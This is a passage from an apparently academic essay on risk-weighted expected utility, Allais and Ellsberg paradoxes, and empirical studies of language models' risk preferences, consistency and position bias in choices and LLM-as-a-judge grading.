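Buchak's solution lets people care about how spread out a gamble's outcomes are, as well as the value of each outcome. Buchak compares two people who both prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to treat Bob as if he, like Alice, cared less about the second $50 than the first.

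For a gamble with two outcomes, expected utility equals

u(low) + p × [u(high) − u(low)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome. Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, replaces p with r(p), the weight that the chooser gives to a chance of improving on the worst outcome. If Bob values every dollar equally, the safe lottery is worth 4.5 + r(½), and the risky one 1 + 8.5 × r(½). He prefers the safe one whenever r(½) is below about 0.47. With a weight of 0.46, he would still accept a coin toss that risked $25 if it could win him $30, so his caution does not have the absurd consequence that expected utility implies.

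The theory also allows a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function fits both choices. Buchak's theory allows both for someone who values $5 million twice as much as $1 million and whose r(p) is p². The first two gambles are then worth 0.02 and 0.0121, the certain million 1, and the last gamble 0.9901.

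Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts maximising expected utility as one rational way to choose, but denies that it is the only one. Pettigrew (2020) defends the standard theory in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* by showing that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One familiar way to do this is to describe outcomes in more detail, so that winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. But it is hard to know how much detail to allow, because if "losing 500" and "failing to gain 500" also count as different outcomes, the framing effect is no longer an inconsistency.

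*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) argues that expected utility is too strict. It also objects to Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, because that theory can break the rule that someone who is indifferent between two options should not mind letting a coin decide between them.

Buchak's theory doesn't settle the dispute over ambiguity. It still assigns one probability to each colour of ball, so it can't justify preferring both red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn. Ellsberg objects to a deeper assumption, the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. If the ball is yellow, neither bet in the first choice pays anything, and both bets in the second pay $100. Anyone who prefers red in the first choice should therefore prefer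 "red or yellow" in the second.

Ellsberg asked people to reconsider their answers in the light of these rules. Some followed the rules, and others broke them and felt guilty. A number of thoughtful people kept their original choices, including Savage, who had formulated the rules, so it is hard to dismiss those choices as careless. Ellsberg's evidence was informal and came mostly from colleagues. His explanation is that people care about how good their information is, as well as how likely each event seems. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, agree that the behaviour violates key axioms of rationality and describe it as ubiquitous. It is still an open question whether the people are mistaken or the axioms are wrong.

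People who reflect on their choices respond differently to framing effects than to ambiguity aversion. Kahneman and Tversky report that people who see their conflicting answers to the 600-person disease problem still feel drawn to both but want to be consistent. That difference is a good reason to treat framing effects as errors and ambiguity aversion as disputed. Showing a language model its conflicting answers is less informative, since it may change an answer just because someone has questioned it.

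The table shows which choices each standard allows.

| Choice | Highest average payoff | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.50 or $4.50 over $9.50 or $1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Switching in the 1,000 and 2,000 pair | Yes, because the averages tie | No | No |
| Both common choices in Allais's problem | No | No | Yes |
| Both common choices in Ellsberg's urn | No | No | No |
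| Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A | No | No | No |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer challenged the standards for objective questions too. In the 1990s, he argued that many supposed errors violate only a narrow version of probability theory. Some statisticians define probability as a long-run frequency, so they don't assign probabilities to single cases, such as whether Linda is a bank teller. He also argued that many errors shrink when problems use counts of people, which fits the better results on the disease problem that Johnson and Tubau review.

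Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had already shown that asking for counts instead of probabilities reduces the conjunction fallacy, and that people also make systematic errors about frequencies. They also argued that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, whether or not it makes sense to put a number on either chance. This reply seems right about the Linda problem, since the conjunction rule requires only that one event include the other. Gigerenzer's criticism is stronger when researchers treat one exact number as the only rational answer.

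### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

If only inconsistency counts as an error, researchers need to test for it before they treat a model's choices as preferences. Buchanan and Foster ran such a test in June 2026 on twelve models that answer without written reasoning. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies, and asked for a one-letter answer. Returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. They read the token scores for "A" and "B" directly for the seven models with public weights, and relied mainly on repeated answers for the five closed models.

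They ran six tests. The first, completeness, checks that the model answers with one of the letters offered. Ten of the models did so at least 96% of the time, but Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to other tokens. The second, monotonicity, checks that a model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. Every model passed every time. Buchanan and Foster note that even this test assumes some dislike of risk, since a rational gambler might want the riskier portfolio.

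Continuity requires that if one portfolio is better than a reference and another is worse, gradually changing the worse one into the better one reaches a point where it is exactly as good as the reference. All twelve models also passed this test.

Transitivity requires a model that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. A model that instead preferred C to A could pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the portfolio it started with. Eleven models met the requirement in at least 95.7% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku met it in 85.7%. Random answers would meet it half the time. Some of Haiku's failures may come from estimating close preferences from only 25 answers, but GPT-4o had the same number and never failed.

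The models did much worse on the last two tests. In the reflexivity test, A and B were the same portfolio, so a model should give each letter equal probability. In the test for independence of irrelevant alternatives, the researchers added a third portfolio worse than the other two, which should leave the odds between those two unchanged. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect. The last column is estimated risk aversion, β.

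| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Irrelevant third option | Risk aversion, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
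| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

A score near zero for identical options means the model almost always picked the same letter. This is harmless in itself, because the user gets the same portfolio either way. It becomes a problem when the options differ but are nearly equal in value, because their order can then determine the choice.

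The effect of the third option is harder to defend as a preference. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means that the third option changes the odds between the first two portfolios by a factor of about 15. A change of that size could take the odds from 100:1 to about 7:1, leaving the model's preference the same, or from 3:1 to 1:5, reversing it. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not.

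The models' good results on transitivity also have a limit, because the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results before testing most of the rules. Averaging is a sensible way to look for an underlying preference, but a user who asks once sees only one order and may get less consistent advice than the table suggests.

### How stable the attitude to risk is

Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's attitude to risk with the formula

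V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percentage points. A positive β means risk aversion, and a β of zero means caring only about the average. All twelve estimates were positive. The highest, 0.0114 for Ministral 3, was nearly four times the lowest, 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B.

A difference of that size can change which portfolio a model should choose. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 16% and 40%. With Qwen's β, the first is worth 8.5 and the second 10.2, so Qwen should choose the riskier one. With Ministral's β, they are worth 4.3 and −5.2, so Ministral should choose the safer one, and on this view neither choice is a mistake.

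Two models with the same β can behave differently, because the difference in token scores is κ × (V_A − V_B), and κ varies from model to model. If one portfolio is better by 2 units, at temperature 1 Gemma 4 (κ = 1.48) chooses it about 95% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B (κ = 0.04) would choose it about 52%. A count of choices would make Llama look almost indifferent to risk, although its estimated risk aversion is about twice Gemma's.

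The estimates also depended on wording. When Buchanan and Foster put the same numbers in a more compact format, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, which removed it from the top of the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is close to indifference to risk. These changes are as large as the differences between models, so the conclusion that every model is risk averse is safer for the original prompt than for the models in general. Estimates for other models changed less. Gemma 4's β, for example, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings.

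Asking models to write out their reasoning also changed the estimates. Of four models tested, β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 for Ministral, but rose for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. All four remained risk averse. None of the study's twelve models was among the strongest available in 2026, and the study doesn't show how a dedicated reasoning model would choose.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also found consistent choices without a stable taste. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. A consistency score of 1 means a single utility function could explain all 25 choices. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.000, Qwen2.5-7B 0.980 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.953. Averages for people in similar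 experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980.

However, a model could get a perfect score of 1 by ignoring the exchange rates and always putting 50 points in each account, because one standard utility function produces that rule. The two small models' scores also depended on how the rounds were presented. When all 25 rounds appeared in a single prompt, Llama's average fell to 0.841 and Qwen's to 0.739, while the two larger models' averages hardly changed.

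Wang and colleagues then told the models to act as people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities, education levels and occupations. This never significantly changed the models' consistency, but in games about sharing and risk it changed their choices in 36% of comparisons. Giving the models a list of options instead of letting them answer freely changed their choices in 55%.

In one of these games, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open, earns money for each, and loses everything if one of them contains the game's only bomb. Opening n boxes pays n with probability (100 − n)/100, so the average payoff is highest at 50. DeepSeek and Qwen usually opened exactly 50, which suggests indifference to risk, while GPT-4o and Llama were more cautious than people. A model's attitude to risk when choosing portfolios may therefore not carry over to a different task.

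### Training a model to have a chosen attitude

A default preference can also be changed. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, continuing its training on examples chosen for the purpose. For each pair of portfolios, they computed the gap in token scores that a target β would produce, and trained the model to bring its own gap closer to that target. They also penalised it for favouring a letter or reacting to an irrelevant third option.

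Buchanan and Foster trained two versions, one with a target of 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk, and one with a target of 0.0045. On new pairs of portfolios, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. Based on their standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017, both targets are just outside, though the differences are far too small to matter in practice.

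Training made both versions treat identical options almost equally, raising their scores from 0.836 to 0.994 and 0.987. The score for ignoring an irrelevant option rose from 0.920 to 0.948 in the nearly risk-neutral version but fell to 0.800 in the more cautious one. The more cautious version's transitivity score also fell, from 0.994 to 0.958. Without the extra penalties, the scores for ignoring an irrelevant option were only 0.355 and 0.587. A developer can therefore give a model the right attitude to risk and still make it more sensitive to irrelevant changes in the options.

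The experiment is good evidence that a developer can set a model's attitude to risk in a narrow task. The training and test questions had the same form, so the experiment doesn't show that the new attitude would hold if the wording changed, or extend to decisions about insurance or a business plan.

### Whether models have one set of preferences

Other researchers have looked for coherent preferences beyond money. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), 23 models chose between pairs of possible states of the world. Cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer as models grew, and fell below 1% in the largest. A single utility ranking also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) supports the finding about rankings. In seven newer models, rankings fitted to some of the choices about religions, animals, countries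 and policies predicted an average of 94% of the rest.

Later papers dispute how much this proves. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of statements is too easy a test, because coherent values should also extend to new cases. When the researchers systematically varied details of the statements, models were less coherent than the earlier work had suggested, and coherence seemed to depend more on reasoning than on model size.

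*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter version of transitivity. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and its inconsistencies are random noise, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Choosing A over C only 60% of the time would break this rule without creating a cycle. Every model in the study broke the rule significantly, and random noise around a single ranking could not explain the results.

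A model that switches between several rankings could produce exactly the percentages in the example if it used the order A, B, C in 60% of calls, B, C, A in 20% and C, A, B in 20%. This also explains how both groups of researchers could be right. A model can have almost no cycles, and a single ranking can predict most of its choices, even if the model does not have one stable set of preferences.

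Preferences expressed as amounts of money are even less consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are $30 for one item and $20 for another, the person should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers broke rules like this one, and no single utility function could represent them faithfully.

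Some apparent inconsistencies may be occasional slips. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates slips from preferences by assuming that a model usually chooses according to its preferences but sometimes picks an option at random. These slips should matter less as the number of answers grows, but switching between rankings would matter just as much, and it is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to treat a model's choices as its preferences.

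### When a consistent default is wrong for the user

Even a perfectly consistent model can choose badly for the person it serves. People have some right to their own tastes, partly because they live with the results. A model that picks a user's pension fund does not own the money and will not retire on it, so its preference for caution does not deserve the same respect. Once the user's wishes are known, the model's choice can be wrong because it does not fit them.

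Of the two portfolios described earlier, an investor with Qwen 3 8B's attitude to risk would prefer the one with a 16% return and a 40% standard deviation. If she let Ministral choose, she would get the one with a 10% return and a 20% standard deviation. By her own standard, that is as bad as losing about two percentage points of return every year. Ministral could make this choice even if it passed every test of consistency.

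Ford and colleagues' findings suggest that asking a model to estimate the user's preferences is not yet reliable. Fine-tuning alone doesn't solve the problem either, because someone still has to choose which preferences to train into the model. A bank that trains its model to take one attitude to risk for all customers will give the same advice to a 25-year-old with a secure job and a widow living on her savings.

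## Whether order effects depend on the type of question or on how close the options are

If models show more bias on preference questions than on objective ones, the reason may be how close the options are rather than the type of question. Researchers who write preference questions usually pick options that are close in value, because a choice between $800 and $8 would reveal nothing about anyone's attitude to risk. In a factual question, one option is often clearly better to anyone who knows the answer. A small irrelevant influence is enough to change a choice only when the options are close, so preference questions could look more biased even if the influence were equally strong everywhere.

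Order effects are a good test of this explanation because the order of two options is normally unrelated to their merits. A researcher can also swap any pair, whether the question is about capital cities or job applicants.

### Options, rankings and survey questions

People who read a list of options tend to favour the early ones, and people who hear a list read aloud tend to favour the late ones. But swapping the two statements in the Linda problem did not change how Tversky and Kahneman's students answered. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and models chose titles from randomly ordered lists, and position affected the people more than it affected most of the models.

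When people have to remember or rank many items, they pay more attention to those at the beginning and end of the list than to those in the middle, which psychologists call the serial position effect. *SCOPE* (2025) compares this effect with models' answers to multiple-choice questions. With five options, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Llama models favoured the first, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the fourth or last. The resemblance is loose, because each model leaned towards one end of the list and people favour both.

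The order of questions in a survey works differently, because an earlier question can change how people understand a later one. In an American experiment from the 1940s, people were more willing to let communist reporters work in the United States if they had first answered a question about American reporters in the Soviet Union. The usual experiment on a language model cannot detect this effect, because it sends each question as a new request. Jhang found that gpt-oss-120b followed the conjunction rule when it saw all the statements together, but not when it saw them in separate calls. This shows that neighbouring questions matter, but not what would happen if two questions changed places.

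### A formula for a forced choice

Suppose a model must choose between A and B and answer with one letter. A simple formula for the probability that it picks A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(d + p)/t)),

where d is the difference in value between A and B, p is the bonus for being listed first, and t is the temperature. When A is listed second, p counts against it and becomes negative. The formula is the rule that turns token scores into probabilities, applied to two options, so d and p are both measured in token scores. As Buchanan and Foster point out, economists have used the same form for human choices since the 1970s, but they have to infer the scores from what people choose. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) adds a similar position term to a statistical model of multiple-choice tests.

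The table shows the result when p is 0.8 and t is 1.

| Advantage of A (d) | A chosen when listed first | A chosen when listed second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| 0.5 | 79% | 43% | 36 points |
| 2 | 94% | 77% | 17 points |
| 4 | 99% | 96% | 3 points |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 points |

In the second row, A is the better option, but B wins 57% of the time when A comes second. The bonus is the same in every row. A researcher who used preference questions with d near 0.5 and factual questions with d near 6 would still find a large order effect on the preference questions and almost none on the factual ones. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model treats the two kinds of question differently.

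A bonus of 0.8 is realistic. Buchanan and Foster's estimates for seven open models ranged from −0.57 for Gemma 4, which favoured the second portfolio, to 1.38 for Qwen 3 14B.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the effect. At temperature zero, the model always picks the option with the higher total, so order decides every choice in which the difference in value is smaller than the bonus. Researchers often count "flips", the pairs in which a model picks the same position in both orders, but at higher temperatures random sampling also produces flips. With d at 0.5 and no order bonus, a model at temperature 1 would flip on 47% of pairs. With a bonus of 0.8, it would flip on 54%. A flip rate therefore means little unless the researcher also knows how often the model changes its answer to an identical prompt.

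### Portfolios with small and large differences

Buchanan and Foster tested how order effects change with the gap between options. They showed each of seven models 180 pairs of portfolios of each of three kinds, in both orders. In the first kind, one portfolio had a higher return and less risk. In the second, the portfolio with the higher return had more risk. In the third, the two portfolios were equally good given the model's estimated attitude to risk. The gap in the table is the average difference in token scores after removing the effect of position.

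| Portfolio pair | Average gap | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|---|
| One better on both return and risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Equal estimated value | 1.8 | 42% |

The first kind of pair almost has a right answer, so the difference between 0% and 14% could come from the type of question as well as the gap between the options. The increase from 14% to 42% is the clearest evidence that closeness matters even when the type of question stays the same, because both figures come from questions about trading return against risk.

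By Buchanan and Foster's own figures, a user would have received a different portfolio in 14% of trade-offs if the options had been listed in the opposite order. This contradicts the statement in their main text that models show this bias only when the two portfolios are identical.

The formula is worse at predicting which position the model will favour. It treats p as a constant, but for Qwen 3 8B the estimate was 0.30 on one set of portfolio pairs and averaged −0.99 over ten randomly drawn sets. The favoured position reversed even though the model and the wording were the same.

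### Models that grade answers

Developers often use one model to grade other models' answers, because having people compare thousands of answers is slow and expensive. This grading is partly objective, since an answer may contain a factual error, and partly a matter of taste. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found that most of the graders it tested favoured whichever answer came first.

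Later results vary widely. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. The favored position also varies, even for a single model. GPT-4o mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it chose whichever answer came second in 273 of its 329 order-dependent verdicts.

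Random error can't explain most of these order effects. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B had the highest score for repeating its own verdicts, 0.992 out of 1, but also one of the largest position biases. The two can occur together because a grader that always picks the first answer repeats its verdicts perfectly.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) examined whether closeness explains the inconsistency by testing 15 graders on two benchmarks, MTBench (general tasks) and DevBench (software development). On MTBench, the rate at which graders chose the same winner in both orders ranged from 57% (Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro) to 82% (GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Consistency rose with the difference in quality between the two candidates for every grader.

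However, they calculated the difference in quality from the graders' own verdicts and counted each flip as a tie. If a candidate wins W pairs in both orders and loses L pairs in both orders, out of n pairs in total, their measure of the gap is

|W − L| / (2n).

W + L can't be larger than the number of consistent pairs, so the gap can't be larger than half the consistency rate. A grader that flips on 60 of 100 pairs can't produce a gap above 0.20, even if one candidate is far better, while a grader that flips on 10 can produce a gap of 0.45. Some of the relationship between closeness and consistency therefore comes from how the gap is calculated.

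The relationship is weaker when the gap in quality is measured independently of the model. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) used pairs of research papers and measured the gap by human reviewers' scores. Verdicts were more consistent for pairs with a larger gap, but the relationship was small, though statistically significant. Reviewers often disagree with each other, and a model may judge papers by different criteria, so we would expect a roughly similar result even if order effects were mainly caused by how close the papers are by the model's own criteria.

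### Summaries of equal length

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs that were close by design. Four models summarised 200 *Guardian* science articles, and four graders compared the summaries. At first, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner. That share fell to 57% after the researchers made every summary about a tenth as long as its article. The graders still changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order was swapped, depending on the grader and the prompt's layout.

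The pairs that produced flips were hardly more alike than the others. On a scale of textual similarity where 1 means identical, they averaged 0.876, compared with 0.868 for pairs with a consistent winner. This is weak evidence against the closeness explanation, because textual similarity is a poor measure of closeness in quality. Two summaries can differ by a single word that makes one of them false, or share few words and be equally good. Nearly all the pairs were also very similar, which left little variation for the test to detect.

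The layout of the prompt strongly affected whether graders favoured the first or second summary. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary both times in 52% of pairs and the second both times in 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of grader and layout, the grader favoured the summary next to the article. An apparent preference for the first option may therefore be a preference for the option next to something else in the prompt.

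Adding only the option to declare a tie increased inconsistency in six of the eight combinations, partly because graders declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, but when the article came first, its inconsistency rate still rose from 53% to 70%.

Zarei and colleagues then had the graders judge four criteria separately. When they also allowed ties and asked for a written analysis first, inconsistency was 44% to 65% lower than with separate criteria alone. Much of the improvement came from verdicts of "equal" in both orders, which made up at least half of all results. These verdicts are consistent, but they don't help anyone who needs to pick a summary, and no human checked whether the tied summaries were equal.

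With both changes, the median rate of inconsistency was 43% for informativeness, 15% for consistency, 10% for coherence and 4% for fluency. In research on summaries, "consistency" usually means factual agreement with the source, which makes it the most objective of the four. Fluency is closer to taste but had the lowest rate, so the differences in rate do not match the distinction between facts and preferences.

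### Choosing from more than two

Shi and colleagues also asked four graders to pick the best of three answers. GPT-4o picked the same winner in every order 76% of the time with two answers and 68% with three, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 70% to 34%. Some decline is expected, because a grader choosing at random would be consistent half the time with two answers and one time in nine with three answers in three orders. GPT-4o's drop of eight percentage points is small by comparison.

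Order effects also depend on the ranking method. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the most position bias when a model ranked a whole list directly, and the least when it first compared the items in pairs.

### Questions with a right answer

If closeness is the cause, order effects should also appear on objective questions when the model is unsure, and they do. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters* found early on that reordering the options in multiple-choice tests could change models' results by up to 75%. *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, by Wei, Liao and colleagues, reports that fourteen models that read both images and text are also sensitive to option order. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picked earlier positions as the number of options grew, although the right answers were spread evenly. The trend remained when the researchers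 reversed the numbering.

Order has little effect on questions that a model can answer accurately. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that order changed Gemma 4 31B's answers on 0% to 2.4% of items in three easy classification tasks, where the model was about 97% to 99% accurate. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, position decided 36% of the same model's choices between portfolios of equal estimated value.

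Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) come closest to directly comparing factual and subjective questions in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*. They gave five models 7,609 factual questions in Italian, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The models answered with a passage containing the answer, and then without the passage. In a third version, both answers were nonsense. The subjective questions were in English. One set asked which of two answers was more useful, and another which of two replies in an online debate was more persuasive, with human verdicts as the standard.

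The table shows results averaged across the five models. The order gap is the absolute difference in accuracy between listing the preferred answer first and listing it second.

| Question | Average accuracy | Order gap |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, with the passage | 91% | 3 points |
| Factual, without the passage | 65% | 15 points |
| Two nonsense answers | No right answer | 35 points |
| More useful answer | 64% | 25 points |
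| More persuasive reply | 57% | 46 points |

The first two rows use the same objective questions and the same answers. Removing the passage made the models less sure and increased the order gap fivefold, so order effects aren't confined to questions of preference.

The comparison between the second and fourth rows is harder to interpret. Average accuracy is almost equal, but the order gap is 10 points larger for the subjective questions. This may be an effect of the type of question, but it may also reflect how close the options are, because sets of questions with equal accuracy can differ in closeness. Suppose p is 0.8 in the formula, and a model always answers 40% of the questions correctly and is indifferent between the options on the rest. It would be right 70% of the time on average, with an order gap of 23 points. A model with a slight preference for the right answer on every question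 (d = 1) would also be right 70% of the time, but its gap would be 31 points. Factual questions probably resemble the first case, since a model tends either to have learned a fact or not, while judgements of usefulness may resemble the second.

The factual and subjective questions also differ in other ways, including the language and the length of the answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave many invalid answers to the factual questions when they were asked without the passage. Excluding this model lowers the two gaps to 9 and 20 points, and average accuracy is then 70% for the factual questions and 65% for the subjective ones.

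The debate replies provide better evidence that the kind of question matters. Four of the five models did better on the usefulness questions when the preferred answer came first, but all five did much better on the debates when it came second. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that the stronger argument tends to come later, as a rebuttal. If so, the subject of a question affects the direction of p, which closeness alone can't explain. But this difference in direction might have nothing to do with whether a question is about facts or preferences, because a factual dispute written as a debate could produce the same effect.

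### Applicants, products and opinions

Several studies have found large order effects on preference questions. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B picked the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, when chance would give about 37%. Telling the models that order was unrelated to quality greatly reduced this bias, but a similar instruction had almost no effect when the models compared pairs. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models chose between texts by people and texts by models in 27 sets of trials. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the choices in each set, with a median of 40%.

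*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes prompts meant to give a particular candidate a 50% chance of selection. GPT-4's probability of selecting that candidate was often close to 0% or 100%, depending on the order of the candidates. That fits the formula if position had a large effect on GPT-4's token scores.

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tried to separate harmless tie-breaking from real distortion in choices that included résumé comparisons. They sorted preferences into robust, fragile and indifferent, and found that order could make a model choose a strictly inferior option. Order effects were also usually stronger than gender bias. They describe these as failures not seen in human decision-making, but the formula predicts that any chooser with a small d and a larger p, human or not, will choose a slightly worse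 option because of its position.

Other preference questions show much smaller effects. When Jev compared pairs of statements for two political science studies, *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) recorded flips on 8.8% and 8.5% of pairs. Repeating identical requests changed the winner in 1.4% of cases, so order accounts for most of the flips. Jev favoured the second statement in one study and neither position in the other.

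*CCD-Bench* (2025) tests 17 models on 2,182 value dilemmas, each with ten possible answers that reflect different cultures. It classes the position bias as negligible, which may understate it. If order had no effect, each culture's answer would be listed first in 10% of the cases where models chose it, but the figure reached 15.6% for one culture. Pooling the results also lets opposite biases in different models cancel out.

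Order effects aren't always large for preference questions or small for objective ones. How close the options are explains the size of the effect better than the type of question does. It doesn't explain the direction, which changes with the layout, the subject and the model.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

The formula describes an answer of one letter or word. If a model writes a paragraph first, the order of the options can influence that paragraph, and the final letter then mostly restates the paragraph's conclusion.

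Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, and the order effect grew in size in all four. The estimate of p rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 8B, it changed sign, from 0.30 to −1.14. These figures exaggerate the change, because reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios. Relative to the value of the portfolios, the order bonus became 1.6 to 3.2 times as large.

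Evidence is mixed on whether writing out their reasoning makes graders less sensitive to order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found fewer cases of extreme position bias when graders did not write out their reasoning. When Zarei and colleagues had graders write an analysis and did not allow ties, inconsistency fell in five of eight combinations and rose in three. But gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, had the lowest flip rate of their four graders when it had to pick a winner. Results from small models that explain their answers on request may not apply to models trained to reason.

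### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare objective and preference questions with the same d. Researchers can estimate d and p separately by asking each question many times in both orders. If P₁ is the share of calls in which the model chooses A when A is first, and P₂ is the share when A is second, then

d = (t/2) × [ln(P₁/(1 − P₁)) + ln(P₂/(1 − P₂))]

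p = (t/2) × [ln(P₁/(1 − P₁)) − ln(P₂/(1 − P₂))].

Values of about 0.5 and 0.8 can be recovered from shares of 79% and 43% at temperature 1. For open models, it is enough to read the token scores once in each order.

The two kinds of question should also look alike. For example, one lottery might offer a 37% chance of $412 and another a 43% chance of $358, which are worth $152.44 and $153.94 on average. Researchers could ask a model which lottery has the higher average payoff, an objective question that is hard when the model must answer with a single letter. They could then use the same text for a preference question by asking which lottery the model would take. With a few hundred pairs, some nearly tied and some very unequal, they could match objective and preference questions that have the same d and compare their values of p.

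If closeness is the whole explanation, p should be about the same for both kinds of question at any given d. If preference questions are inherently more prone to bias, p should be further from zero for them at every level of d. The experiment would need several layouts, because a difference found when the question comes before the lotteries might disappear when it comes after them.

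## Whether training and greater capability widen the gap

Bini and colleagues found that the gap between preference and objective questions in the share of human-like answers was 60 percentage points wider in large recent models than in older ones, which suggests a trend. If it continued, models would become nearly flawless on objective questions while their answers to preference questions became more like people's.

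The gap can also widen without any change in preferences. For the four main models, the human-like share on objective questions is 15%. If it fell to 5% while the share on preference questions stayed at 63%, the gap would grow from 48 to 58 percentage points.

### Three possible causes

One possible source of the biases is human writing. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, is trained on many descriptions of human decisions and the reasons people gave for them. If the biases come from this text, base models should already have human-like biases on both kinds of question, and later training should change them little.

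Bini and colleagues propose two explanations, neither of which they tested. For preference questions, they suspect that human feedback makes models' choices more human-like, because raters may reward answers that match their own caution or dislike of losses. If so, human-like choices should become more common when developers add feedback, mainly on preference questions. For objective questions, they conjecture that more data and computing power help a model identify statistical facts.

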